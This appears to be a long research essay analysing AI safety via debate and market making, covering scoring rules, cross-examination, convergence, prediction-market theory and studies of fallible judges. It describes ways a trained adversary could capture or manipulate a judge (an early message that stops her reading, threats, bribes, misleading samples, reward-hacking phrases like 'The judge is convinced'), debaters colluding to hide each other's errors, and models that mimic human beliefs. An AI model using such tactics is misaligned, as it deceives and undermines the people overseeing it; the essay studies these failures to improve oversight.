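Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* uses a simpler rule to penalize bad arguments. After each statement, the judge decides whether it seems to defeat the previous one, assuming for now that no later statement will defeat it. A debater scores +1 for defeating the opponent's previous argument, −2 when the opponent defeats the debater's argument, and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing. The scores add up over the debate, which ends with some probability after each statement or when neither side has more to say.

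In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill he has found. One AI system recommends a kitten. The other replies that he may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends buying doughnuts for his colleagues. The judge is convinced, so the first system gets −2 and the second +1. The first system then points out that his friend Sally would take the kitten, and that his colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, the second system concedes, and both finish with −1.

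Losing has to cost more than winning earns because the debate might end at any moment. Suppose a debater is tempted to make a false rebuttal that will convince the judge until the opponent exposes it. Let e be the probability that the debate ends before the opponent can reply, and k the penalty for a defeated argument. The expected score for the false rebuttal is

1 − k(1 − e).

If k = 1, this equals e, so trying for the last word is always worthwhile. If k = 2, it equals 2e − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to end. A debater that has already lied also has no reason to lie again, because conceding stops its losses, whereas a losing debater in an ordinary debate loses nothing more by continuing to lie.

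The larger penalty also discourages honest criticism. Suppose a debater sees a real flaw and has a 60% chance of convincing the judge of it, but the opponent has a 35% chance of then defeating the criticism with a false reply. With k = 2, the expected score is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, so the debater should stay quiet. With k = 1, it is +0.25. As Demski points out, speaking up when k = 2 is only worthwhile if the debater believes its criticism is more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest answer to it.

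Vojtech Kovařík had argued for keeping debate zero-sum because of incentives like this. If two debaters can lose points together, they share an interest in avoiding the loss, for example by not pointing out each other's mistakes. Demski accepts that this is a problem if the debaters don't expect each other to be honest. Honesty is an equilibrium under his scoring, but there may be others, and training would have to find the honest one. After a discussion with Rohin Shah, he added that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scores. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, however the debaters are scored.

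Demski also thinks his scoring would let researchers penalise lying in both debaters, if they could reliably detect it inside a model, because his game never requires anyone to lie. He thinks such a penalty might stall training in ordinary debate, where the second debater has to find a plausible lie if the first has given the best answer. This objection seems too strong for Irving and colleagues' version, since both debaters can give the same answer.

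The −2 works a little like the negative rewards in the marginal-value mechanism, because an argument that first impressed the judge can end up losing points for its author. But each of Demski's scores depends only on a statement and the reply to it, so the game suits fairly myopic debaters, and the judge doesn't change a score if a third statement shows that the reply was wrong. The debater that made the original argument has to win its point back by making the third statement itself.

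### Cross-examination

Grace's expert can leave evidence out, but she can't make it up, because the buyer verifies each piece. A language model that writes arguments can do both. Shah gives an example in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. The judge wants the sum of 100 numbers, which is about 1,000. The adversary says it picked two of them at random and got 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 25 × 100 = 2,500. It actually chose two of the largest numbers. The judge can confirm that 20 and 30 are on the list, but not how the adversary chose them.

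Hubinger suggests that cross-examination might catch bad-faith arguments like this one. In the next round, the adversary can question a stored copy of itself from when it wrote the argument, looking for contradictions. It might ask how the copy selected the two numbers, or ask for two more chosen by the same method. It can also examine the copy's internal computations, as far as interpretability tools allow.

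Under Hubinger's reward, the adversary scores highly for exposing a lie. Suppose M gives a probability of 0.2 that the sum exceeds 2,000, and the false sample raises this to 0.8. The adversary earns 0.6. If it exposes the lie in the next round, M returns to 0.2 and the adversary earns another 0.6. After enough such cases, M should learn that false samples like this don't affect the judge's final answer. Its prediction will then stay near 0.2 when it is given one, so the adversary will earn nothing by lying.

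At first, the adversary is rewarded both for lying and for exposing its own lies. Per-step myopia is needed here too, because an adversary that planned ahead could tell easily exposed lies to collect both rewards. The incentive to lie disappears only as M learns to expect the exposure.

It might also be possible to ask the stored copy whether it left out anything that would have changed the judge's mind. This would address the bank problem, where every statement was true, but only if the copy answered honestly or contradicted itself in a way the judge could recognise.

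Hubinger says cross-examination should deter lies that the adversary can expose, but he only hopes that these include all lies. A copy whose lies are consistent may go undetected, and questioning won't reveal a lie if the copy believes its false claim. Cross-examination also does nothing to keep M honest, and M is the model people will use.

### Capturing the judge with an early message

All these corrections depend on the judge paying attention to later arguments. One commenter on Hubinger's post described how the adversary could prevent this. Its first argument would manipulate the judge into an answer as far as possible from M's opening prediction, and also convince her not to read anything else. M's prediction would move to the new answer and stay there, because she wouldn't read anything the adversary wrote afterwards. In another commenter's version, the message makes her run out of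 the room. M's predictions stop changing if M predicts that she would react this way, even if she never actually does.

A myopic adversary should look for such a message, since it earns the largest possible reward in a single round. In the malpractice case, M started at 0.30 and the argument about late drainage earned 0.40. A message that fixed the judge at 0.99 would earn 0.69. Hindsight rewards would make matters worse, because the judge would look back with the opinion that the message gave her. Under the logarithmic score, the message would earn 1.14, compared with 0.20 for late drainage. Cross-examination would also fail if she never reads the results. If messages like this regularly worked in training, M's opening predictions would start to reflect them.

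The commenter who raised the problem added that debate seems to share it. A debater could also use its first statement to turn the judge against everything the opponent says later.

The designer can make this harder by requiring the judge to read the whole transcript before answering, since in market making she answers only after the conversation is over. That would deal with a message that makes her stop reading, but not with one that makes her dismiss whatever follows. Christiano expects a strongly motivated critic to try "any trick at their disposal", including threats, desperate emotional appeals and claims that a flaw is serious but too subtle to explain. On Arbital, he suggests calling some of these contests a tie, so that the employer doesn't use the plan but the critic gets no reward for defeating it. In market making, the adversary would similarly get nothing for a message that worked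 by such means. Somebody would still have to recognise that the message had worked this way, and a judge under its influence might not be the right person to do so.

Another option is a reward that doesn't depend on persuading a judge. Peer prediction, a method from game theory, scores an informant's answer by how much it helps to predict what other informants say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models. A language model acting as judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. But it needs several informants who don't coordinate their answers, which is hard to ensure with copies of one model. It also doesn't aim to predict the judge's considered judgement, so it offers little help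 with questions like which holiday to choose, where the answer depends on what she would want.

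## When do the predictions settle?

Hubinger's procedure continues until M's predictions stop changing, but they can settle on the wrong answer. "Convergence" can mean three things here: M's prediction stops changing within one conversation, further training no longer changes M or Adv, or the judge reaches an answer that no further argument would change. That last answer is the considered judgement that M should predict.

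| What has converged | What this requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| M's prediction in one conversation | Adv's latest arguments gave M no reason to change its forecast | M may misread the judge, or Adv may have missed an argument |
| M and Adv in training | Neither model can reduce its own loss by changing alone | M's prediction may still move in every conversation |
| The judge's answer | No argument or combination of arguments would change it | The answer may be false |

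If the judge's answer is final and M predicts her well, M's prediction will stop moving too. But a steady prediction doesn't show that the judge's answer is final, because an untrained M that answers 0.5 to everything never changes its prediction. Predictions can also keep moving after training has finished. In the earlier example of three laboratory tests, M's probability was right at every step, but the results still changed it because M couldn't know them in advance.

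### Why a good forecast runs out of movement

On a yes-or-no question, a well-trained M makes only a limited number of large moves. Suppose that M's prediction is always the average of the judge's final answers over all conversations that begin with the same transcript. M then can't expect its next prediction to be higher or lower than its present one, because it would already have adjusted. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Its moves are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up:

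E[(p₂ − p₁)²] + E[(p₃ − p₂)²] + … + E[(h − p_T)²] = E[(h − p₁)²] ≤ p₁(1 − p₁) ≤ 1/4,

where p_T is M's last prediction and h is the judge's answer. Each move of 0.1 or more contributes at least 0.01 to the sum, so a conversation contains at most 25 such moves on average, however long it lasts.

This holds even if the judge is biased or gullible, because M only has to forecast her answers, whatever causes them. But M's averages are only right for the arguments Adv currently makes. If those arguments change, M has to relearn the averages. The predictions also stop moving when Adv has merely run out of arguments, even though others might still change the judge's mind.

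### When to end the conversation

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* pointed out that the judge's opinion when the rounds run out may be essentially random if she is still far from a considered view. This would matter less if she stayed uncertain until she reached one, but most people find that hard. The commenter suggested stopping at convergence, as Hubinger intended, and throwing out questions that take too long.

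That rule can end the conversation too early as M improves. Suppose M has learnt that the judge in the malpractice case ends at 0.62 after hearing about both the late drainage and the missed appointment. M opens at 0.62. Adv brings up the drainage, and M stays at 0.62 because it predicts that the appointment will come up next. The conversation ends because M's prediction hasn't changed. The judge, having heard only about the drainage, answers 0.70, and training then moves M away from the correct forecast of 0.62.

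Waiting for several rounds without a change in M's prediction before stopping only postpones the problem. If M's predictions are correct from the start, they never change, so every conversation ends after the minimum number of rounds, just as it would under a fixed-length rule.

A designer could avoid this by ending conversations at random, regardless of M's predictions. If each argument has a 5% chance of being the last, the average conversation contains 20 arguments and a few contain many more. M would then learn to predict the judge's average judgement across short and long conversations, which is still not quite her considered judgement. The designer could get closer by letting a random sample of conversations run much longer and training M only on those, but this would take more of the judge's time.

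### Coins that keep the prediction moving

Rohin Shah doubted that training would make M settle on the right answer. In his example, somebody flips a large number of coins and asks how many came up heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. She counts each coin she hasn't seen as half a head, which is reasonable if Adv picks at random which coins to show her.

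Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 of them heads, and the judge sees ten. Her estimate starts at 500. Every head raises it by 0.5 and every tail lowers it by 0.5. If Adv picks at random, she will see 5.2 heads on average, so M's best opening forecast is

5.2 + 990/2 = 500.2.

M has access to the true number, 520, but its task is to forecast her answer. Each coin moves M's forecast by slightly less than 0.5 on average, because M can't predict which coin Adv will show next. Adv therefore earns about 0.5 in every round and always has an incentive to reveal another coin. The limit of 25 large moves doesn't apply, since a count can go far above 1. A stopping rule that ignored moves of less than one head would end the conversation immediately, with M's forecast still near 500.

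If M instead predicted the judge's final answer at once and never changed its prediction, Adv would earn nothing. Adv could do better by varying its arguments so that M can't predict what the judge will hear. There may then be no pure equilibrium, meaning a state in which each model always behaves the same way in the same situation and neither can gain by changing alone. Shah argued that no pure equilibrium exists if, for every answer M might predict, Adv can make an argument that leads the judge to a different one.

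The simplest case has a single coin, which landed heads, and a single round. The judge answers 1 if Adv shows her the coin and 0.5 if Adv makes an irrelevant remark. Neither choice is stable as a habit, because M learns to predict the resulting answer and Adv would then earn 0.5 by switching to the other choice. M learns to predict 1 if Adv always shows the coin and 0.5 if Adv always makes the remark.

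Now suppose Adv shows the coin with probability s. M's best prediction is

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5s.

Showing the coin then earns 0.5(1 − s), and the remark earns 0.5s. These are equal only when s = 1/2, which makes M's prediction 0.75. Training could settle there even though M would have the information that the coin is heads and that the judge would say so if she saw it.

Longer conversations help in this case because Adv has more chances to show the coin. The same calculation gives an opening prediction of 0.875 with two rounds and 0.9375 with three. Longer conversations help much less with 1,000 coins and ten rounds, because most of the coins remain hidden whatever Adv does.

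Hubinger argued that a misleading argument gains Adv nothing in the long run if another argument would undo its effect. Shah replied that this works only if the transcript has room for all the arguments. Hubinger answered that Adv could save space by citing M. Instead of refuting an argument in full, Adv could state that, according to M, the argument should not convince the judge. In the coin example, the judge could also accept M's counts for each half, as she did with sums, though Shah doubted that she would find a suitable strategy for every question.

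### What a myopic adversary must ignore

Hubinger first replied to the coin example that an Adv that sometimes withheld information to keep M uncertain would not be myopic. Shah disagreed, because an Adv that randomises earns a reward in every round, so randomising seems better even for a model that maximises only its reward in the current round.

Shah and Hubinger were holding different things fixed. M's prediction depends on how Adv behaved earlier in training. Shah compared different habits Adv might have and let M's prediction change with each of them. Hubinger wants Adv to take the present M as given, ignoring how its own habits shaped M, and look for the argument that changes M's prediction most. He compared this to causal decision theory, in which an agent counts only what its action would cause. In evidential decision theory, the agent also counts what its action would be evidence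 for, including how a predictor has already learnt to treat agents that act this way. Hubinger thinks the distinction matters for safety because a model that uses evidential reasoning can be deceptive even if it cares only about the current step.

Shah then asked how anyone would train such an Adv. Hubinger suggested starting with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely after they earn a high reward. He thought this would not push Adv away from the kind of myopia he wanted, but would not guarantee that myopia either. A guarantee would need further constraints, such as an overseer that inspects the model's internal computations, and he said it was unknown whether these would work. Shah thought the scheme fails at this point, and guessed that even with unlimited data and model capacity, training on the coin example would not lead M to report the truth.

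The single coin suggests that Shah's worry still applies under Hubinger's definition. Suppose M predicts 1, and Adv takes this as given. Adv's best move is now the irrelevant remark, which earns 0.5, while showing the coin earns nothing. This doesn't depend on M's past. If a designer fully retrains the two models in turn, they cycle. Adv shows the coin, M learns to predict 1, Adv switches to the remark, M learns to predict 0.5, and Adv shows the coin again. If the designer instead makes many small updates to both models at once, they spiral in towards s = 1/2 and a prediction of 0.75.

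*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems of this general kind, which philosophers call Newcomblike. In Newcomb's thought experiment, a predictor decides how much money to put in a box by forecasting whether a player will take only that box. Here M is the predictor and Adv is the player. The paper proves that a value-based learner, one that estimates the reward for each action, can't converge to a policy unless every action the policy chooses is optimal given that policy. In the one-round example, the policy of always showing the coin fails this test. The theorem doesn't cover policy gradient methods, but it gives Shah's guess some support.

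A later post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, tries to define myopia more precisely. It warns that limiting how far ahead a model looks can still leave it with non-myopic incentives. It proposes a decision theory in which an agent assumes that its actions don't influence other agents. That assumption would fit awkwardly with Adv's task, which is to find arguments that influence the judge.

### Facts that matter only together

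The coins keep M's prediction changing, but a prediction can also stay the same when the human hasn't yet heard decisive evidence. The standard example is the exclusive-or of two claims, which is true when exactly one of them is true.

Suppose a nurse wrote either A or B in the patient's notes. On some wards A means an infected wound and B a clean one, and on others the meanings are reversed. Neither the judge nor M knows the letter or the ward's code, and all four combinations are equally likely. Learning only the letter or only the code leaves the probability of infection at 0.5, but learning both reveals whether the wound is infected.

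If each argument can contain only one of these facts, Adv earns nothing by revealing either one first. M's prediction stays at 0.5, the conversation stops, and the judge answers 0.5, as M predicted. Training therefore has no error to correct, even though two more sentences would have made the judge certain.

Per-step myopia makes this failure more likely. An Adv that planned ahead would reveal the letter first to earn 0.5 for the code in the next round, but a myopic Adv has no reason to prefer the letter to an irrelevant remark. Yet Hubinger wants myopia because an Adv that plans ahead can profit by splitting up its facts, as the house surveyor did.

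The failure disappears if one argument can contain both facts, because Adv then earns 0.5 immediately. But Adv still has to find the facts. If three facts out of a thousand matter only in combination, there are about 166 million sets of three to consider, and finding one or two of the right facts earns no reward that could guide the search.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes the same problem for two people who take turns announcing their beliefs. Each has privately flipped a coin, and the question is whether the results differ. Both announce a probability of 0.5, so they agree immediately, although they could work out the answer by sharing their results.

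Reaching agreement is much easier than reaching the right answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) discusses a result of Scott Aaronson's about two honest experts who reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs. How much they need to say before they roughly agree depends only on how close their estimates have to be, not on how much each of them knows. The result doesn't guarantee that their shared estimate is close to what they would believe if they pooled all their information.

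Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the experts' pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already knows the other. Suppose two laboratory tests for infection are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Starting from 0.5, the first result reduces the expected squared error by 0.09, and the second reduces it by only 0.04 more. The letter and the code are complements instead, because the first doesn't reduce the error at all and the second reduces it by 0.25.

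Kong and Schoenebeck prove a similar result for any number of people whose information is independent once the true answer is fixed. If what each of n people still knows privately is worth at most ε, then all of it together is worth at most nε. Hubinger would need a result like this to get from "no single argument would move the prediction" to "no set of arguments would". Even then, a hundred unheard arguments worth up to 0.01 bits each could together be worth one bit, enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

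### When traders reveal what they know

Economists have studied when prices combine information scattered among traders. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) gives the best-known result for strategic traders. In the simpler of its two models, a few traders, each with partial information, take turns revising a public prediction of a security's value. When trading ends, the market reveals the true value and pays each trader for how much his revisions improved the prediction's score under a strictly proper scoring rule.

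The result depends on whether the security is separable. A security is non-separable if, under some set of starting beliefs, every trader expects the same value v whatever he has privately observed, even though the true value may differ from v. The nurse's note is an example, because one trader knows the letter, another knows the code, and both expect 0.5 in every case.

Ostrovsky proves that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable security approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information. For every non-separable security, some starting beliefs allow an equilibrium in which the price doesn't approach that value. To prove the first result, he considers an outsider who sees only the predictions. The outsider's beliefs form a martingale, so they settle down. If they settled while the outsider was still unsure of the value, separability would ensure that some trader could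 keep making a profit by revising the price. That trader would then not be maximising his payoff, as equilibrium requires.

Securities whose value is the sum of what the traders have observed are separable, so if each of 1,000 traders saw one coin, the price would approach the true number, 520 heads, while M's prediction stays near 500. Ostrovsky's traders have unlimited rounds and are paid according to the true number, but M's loss depends on the answer of a judge who has seen ten coins.

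The theorem describes every equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Ostrovsky proves existence for a version of his other model with a limited set of trades, but leaves the question open for the prediction market above when later payments count as much as earlier ones. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) find that small changes in the traders' private information can destroy separability, and they try to solve this by letting traders acquire more signals.

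When traders reveal their information also depends on whether it consists of substitutes or complements. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), traders with substitutes hurry to reveal them in every equilibrium, while those with complements wait as long as they can. A trader who knows only the nurse's letter would rather someone else revealed the code first.

### Markets that never learn the outcome

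Ostrovsky's market eventually reveals the true value, but this may never happen for the questions that market making is meant to answer. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that settles predictions against its own last forecast instead.

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and gives a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability α. When it closes, it pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast, using the same formula as the hindsight reward in the marginal-value mechanism but with the market's last forecast in place of the judge's final probability. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrives after them.

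Without that gap, a forecaster could gain by exaggerating. She earns more when her forecast agrees with a confident final forecast than with an uncertain one, so she has a reason to push later forecasters towards certainty. If enough independent information arrives after her forecast, her influence on the final forecast fades and she does best by reporting honestly. When each private signal is right 80% of the time, the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues requires six further signals. To score 20 forecasters on average, a market would then close with probability 1/26 after each forecast.

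Honest reporting is an equilibrium under five assumptions. First, the forecasters are risk-neutral and reason perfectly, and they all know this about each other. Second, they share the same prior beliefs. Third, different signals always lead a forecaster to different probabilities. Fourth, the signals are independent once the true answer is fixed. Fifth, no signal is too weak or too strong. Other equilibria exist, such as one where everybody repeats the same number, but the forecasters earn nothing in that one. Srinivasan and colleagues leave experimental tests to future work.

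*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) questions whether this design is really a market, since it is closer to sequential peer prediction. It is also sceptical of ordinary markets that pay out on their own final price, and compares them to a bubble with no underlying value. One market on whether experiments would replicate ended up paying out this way when the replications took too long, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected it to pay out on the actual results, so its accuracy is not evidence that a self-resolving market works.

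### What changes when the judge can be persuaded

In market making, the judge acts as the last forecaster. She has read everything, so her answer can serve as a standard for M's earlier predictions. Most of the other assumptions are harder to apply to market making.

| Assumption in the market results | Does it hold in market making? |
|---|---|
| The payoff depends on the truth, or on a well-informed final forecast | Only as far as the judge is well informed; an argument that fools her counts as much as a sound one |
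| Everyone shares a prior and updates on evidence correctly | M may come close, but the judge may not |
| Traders can't change the outcome they are betting on | No, because Adv's arguments determine the judge's answer |
| Later information is independent of the earlier forecaster | No, unless the judge has her own evidence, because every argument comes from Adv |
| The evidence is separable, or consists of substitutes | This depends on the question and on how much one argument can contain |

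The martingale argument still holds, because it depends only on M's forecasts being right on average. M's predictions therefore settle even if the judge is persuadable, but they can settle on the wrong answer. In the market of Srinivasan and colleagues, independent evidence eventually outweighs a misleading forecast. Here, a manipulative message from Adv may have a lasting effect on the judge, because she has no other source of information.

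Even honest traders can settle on the wrong prediction if they don't have precise probabilities in mind. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied ambiguity-averse traders, meaning traders who avoid bets whose odds they can't determine. Separable securities no longer combine these traders' information, and the uninformed market maker can influence the result through the starting price. An experiment confirmed both findings. A judge with only a vague sense of the odds might be influenced in a similar way if Adv quoted M's opening prediction to her.

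### Self-play in debate

The theoretical case for convergence is stronger for debate than for market making. In the same comments, Shah said he thought one could prove that self-play in debate, where a model trains against copies of itself, converges to a Nash equilibrium because the game is zero-sum. In a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. He gave no proof, and any proof would depend on the training method.

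The debate game has an equilibrium. Once the debaters have given their opening answers, each can see everything that has been said, so working backwards from the judge's verdict gives a best statement at every point, and neither debater needs to randomise. Because the game is zero-sum, Alice's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium, so training can't get stuck in one that is worse for her.

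Reaching an equilibrium is harder. The judge in the earlier example prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii, so debaters who choose their answers at the same time are playing rock-paper-scissors. Two models that each learn to beat the other's latest answer will keep cycling through the three destinations. Some learning methods bring the average of the players' past choices close to equilibrium in such games, but the latest version of a debater may still favour one destination.

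Market making can't rely on the theory of zero-sum games, because Adv can gain without M losing. Shah also pointed out that Adv doesn't have a well-defined problem to optimise. Its arguments change the transcript it sees in the next round, but it is trained to disregard this.

### Conditions for settling in the right place

M's settled prediction matches the judge's considered judgement if the following conditions hold.

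- M's forecasts are right on average for the arguments that Adv currently makes.
- Conversations don't end merely because M's prediction has stopped moving.
- The transcript has room for every argument that matters, or the judge can rely on M's answers in place of the missing ones.
- Adv keeps presenting these arguments even when they no longer earn it a reward.
- Adv can find facts that matter only together and fit them into one argument.
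- Once the judge has heard everything, her answer doesn't depend on the order in which she heard it.

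## Is the answer a person would settle on true?

A prediction can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong, because the judge may reason badly about evidence she has heard in full. Suppose 1 in 1,000 careful operations and 1 in 20 negligent ones lead to an infection like the patient's. Adv tells the judge the 1 in 1,000 figure, and she concludes that the surgeon was almost certainly negligent, now putting the probability of malpractice at 0.95.

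The best reply is that only 1 operation in 200 is negligent. Out of a million operations, 5,000 would be negligent, and 250 of those would lead to the infection, as would 995 of the careful operations. The probability of malpractice given the infection is therefore 250/1,245, or about 0.20. But suppose the judge only partly follows this calculation, lowers their estimate to 0.70, and stays there whatever else Adv says. M then does best to predict 0.70 from the start. Cross-examination doesn't help, because all the figures are true.

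In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger admits that even if training produced a model that gives exactly the answer the judge would settle on, he isn't sure that answer would be good. Some incorrect arguments might convince her more than any correct one, even after she has heard every possible counterargument. He still expects market making to do better than debate, but he doesn't hold this view very strongly.

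### Does rebuttal favour the truth?

If Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie, cases like this should be rare. One reason to believe them is that a critic of a wrong answer has a real flaw to point to. The argument in the post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. One model, Alice, proposes a solution. Another, Bob, attacks it as strongly as he can whether or not it is correct, and may even lie. According to the post, his attacks should work better when the solution really is flawed, so training should still favour good solutions.

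The judge in the experiments was a model. When Alice faced no opponent, she learnt to influence it through impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Kenton and colleagues also tried a weakened judge that couldn't solve the problems itself, and Bob easily swayed it. When Alice could reply to him, accuracy rose almost to the level the normal judge had achieved without her reply. So the extra round of argument made up for some of the judge's weakness, at least with these debaters.

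Two older studies examined why judges reached wrong verdicts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the errors to the debater with the correct answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations, a problem that better debaters could fix. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it, so better debaters would not have helped much in these cases. The study shows that a judge can reach the wrong verdict despite a correct rebuttal, but because current models are far stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro,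 it is weak evidence of how often this happens now.

The remaining 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater got the judge to accept a reading that suited the wrong answer.

Training may also make an adversary very good at persuading people. A judge who changes her mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and an equally skilled opponent might be able to counter a false argument. But the more an adversary can sway a judge, the more the accuracy of her final answer depends on whether the truth gives one side an advantage.

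Some tactics, such as the threats Christiano expects from a strongly motivated critic, don't depend on the merits of the case. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that a debater doesn't have to be able to carry out a threat or pay a bribe, as long as the judge believes it can.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

Even a judge who reasons well can only use the evidence she has. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Paul Christiano distinguished a model that reports what it knows from one that predicts what a person would say. Hubinger worked on the problem with him and examined its difficulties in a follow-up post. Later that year, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center.

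The report's main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault and understands far more about what happens inside it than the owners, who watch through a camera. The owners train a model to answer "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where they are sure of the answer. In these cases, the camera shows what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. Then a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The direct translator answers no, and the human simulator answers yes.

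Market making falls between the two. M predicts the answer a person would give after Adv has had a chance to tell her about the screen. The table adds two versions of the theft to show what difference this makes.

| What happened | Direct translator | Predictor of the first reaction | Predictor of considered judgement (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | There | There | There |
| A thief took it in full view of the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
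| A thief put up a screen, and a second camera shows its edge | Gone | There | Gone |
| A thief put up a screen, and only a complex pattern in thousands of sensor readings reveals it | Gone | There | There |

If training includes only cases like the first two, the loss doesn't distinguish the three models. Arguments help in the third case, because Adv can direct the judge to the second camera. In the fourth case, the AI system recognises the pattern, but Adv can't explain it in a way that the judge would accept over what she sees.

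Adding the fourth case to the training data would make matters worse. Suppose the judge hears all of Adv's arguments and still gives a 0.95 probability that the diamond is there. If M predicts 0.95, its loss is 0.20. If it honestly reports 0.05, its loss is 2.85. So training would push M away from the truth whenever the judge's considered judgement is wrong.

One response is to help people understand more, as debate and market making try to do. The Alignment Research Center's report, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", considers this strategy but objects that training may teach a model things faster than anyone can explain them. It also describes how each of several other training methods could produce a human simulator, a model that predicts what a person would answer instead of reporting what it knows. The report treats this outcome as a failure, but it is the stated goal of market making, so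 Hubinger has to rely on the judge's considered judgement being close enough to the truth.

### Errors that a debater can aim for

Random mistakes by judges matter less than systematic ones, because random mistakes average out over repeated judgements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) classified the errors of model judges in 20 conditions. In 14 of these, at least 70% of the errors were wrong answers accepted rather than right answers rejected. A debater can exploit a judge's bias towards acceptance. The most notable exception was a pairing of two Qwen models with a particularly weak judge, whose errors were more evenly split.

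People can also err by deferring to the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol. They suggest that the evaluators gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the language model. A predictor trained on such evaluators' judgements would have its own answers as training targets on the questions where it most needed checking.

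*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what could replace the requirement for good human input if people are sometimes systematically wrong. He assumes that the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may change the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, whichever questions they affect.

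If Bob could decide case by case which answers to reject, he could reject every answer that hurts him. A stored copy of Bob, called Cliff, therefore decides instead. Before the debate, the designer asks Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject more than the permitted fraction. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

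A bigger difficulty is deciding which questions ε refers to. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally ask. A million such questions would include 10,000 that she gets wrong, and a debater that chooses its own sub-claims could steer every debate towards them. The judge would then be wrong in most debates. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but they would still have to assume that she is usually right about those questions.

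Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, asked how anyone could measure ε without known true answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that for some questions, a team of experts with more time could provide better answers. For other questions, he suggested that developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this sets ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

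### Would a jury do better?

A judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. A diverse jury might prevent this, but a jury whose members share a bias would still make the same errors. Voudouris, Witte and Akata make this theoretical argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

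If each juror is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 0.65 on a jury of three and 0.71 on a jury of seven. If each is right with probability 0.4, these figures are 0.35 and 0.29, so adding jurors makes the verdict worse. Jurors who are right about most questions may still all be likely to get the question a debater steers them towards wrong.

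Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI models on 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers told each juror to start with a true or false general belief about the topic. Some juries consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others used five models from three companies and gave them different demographic backgrounds. After the debate, the jurors either voted or discussed the case among themselves.

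Voting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of juries made up of copies, and increasing their size from three to seven made no reliable difference. Discussion led jurors to conform to the majority. Among the copies, jurors in the minority changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

| Jury | Minority juror was right and gave in | Minority juror was wrong and gave in |
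|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three jurors, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven jurors, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

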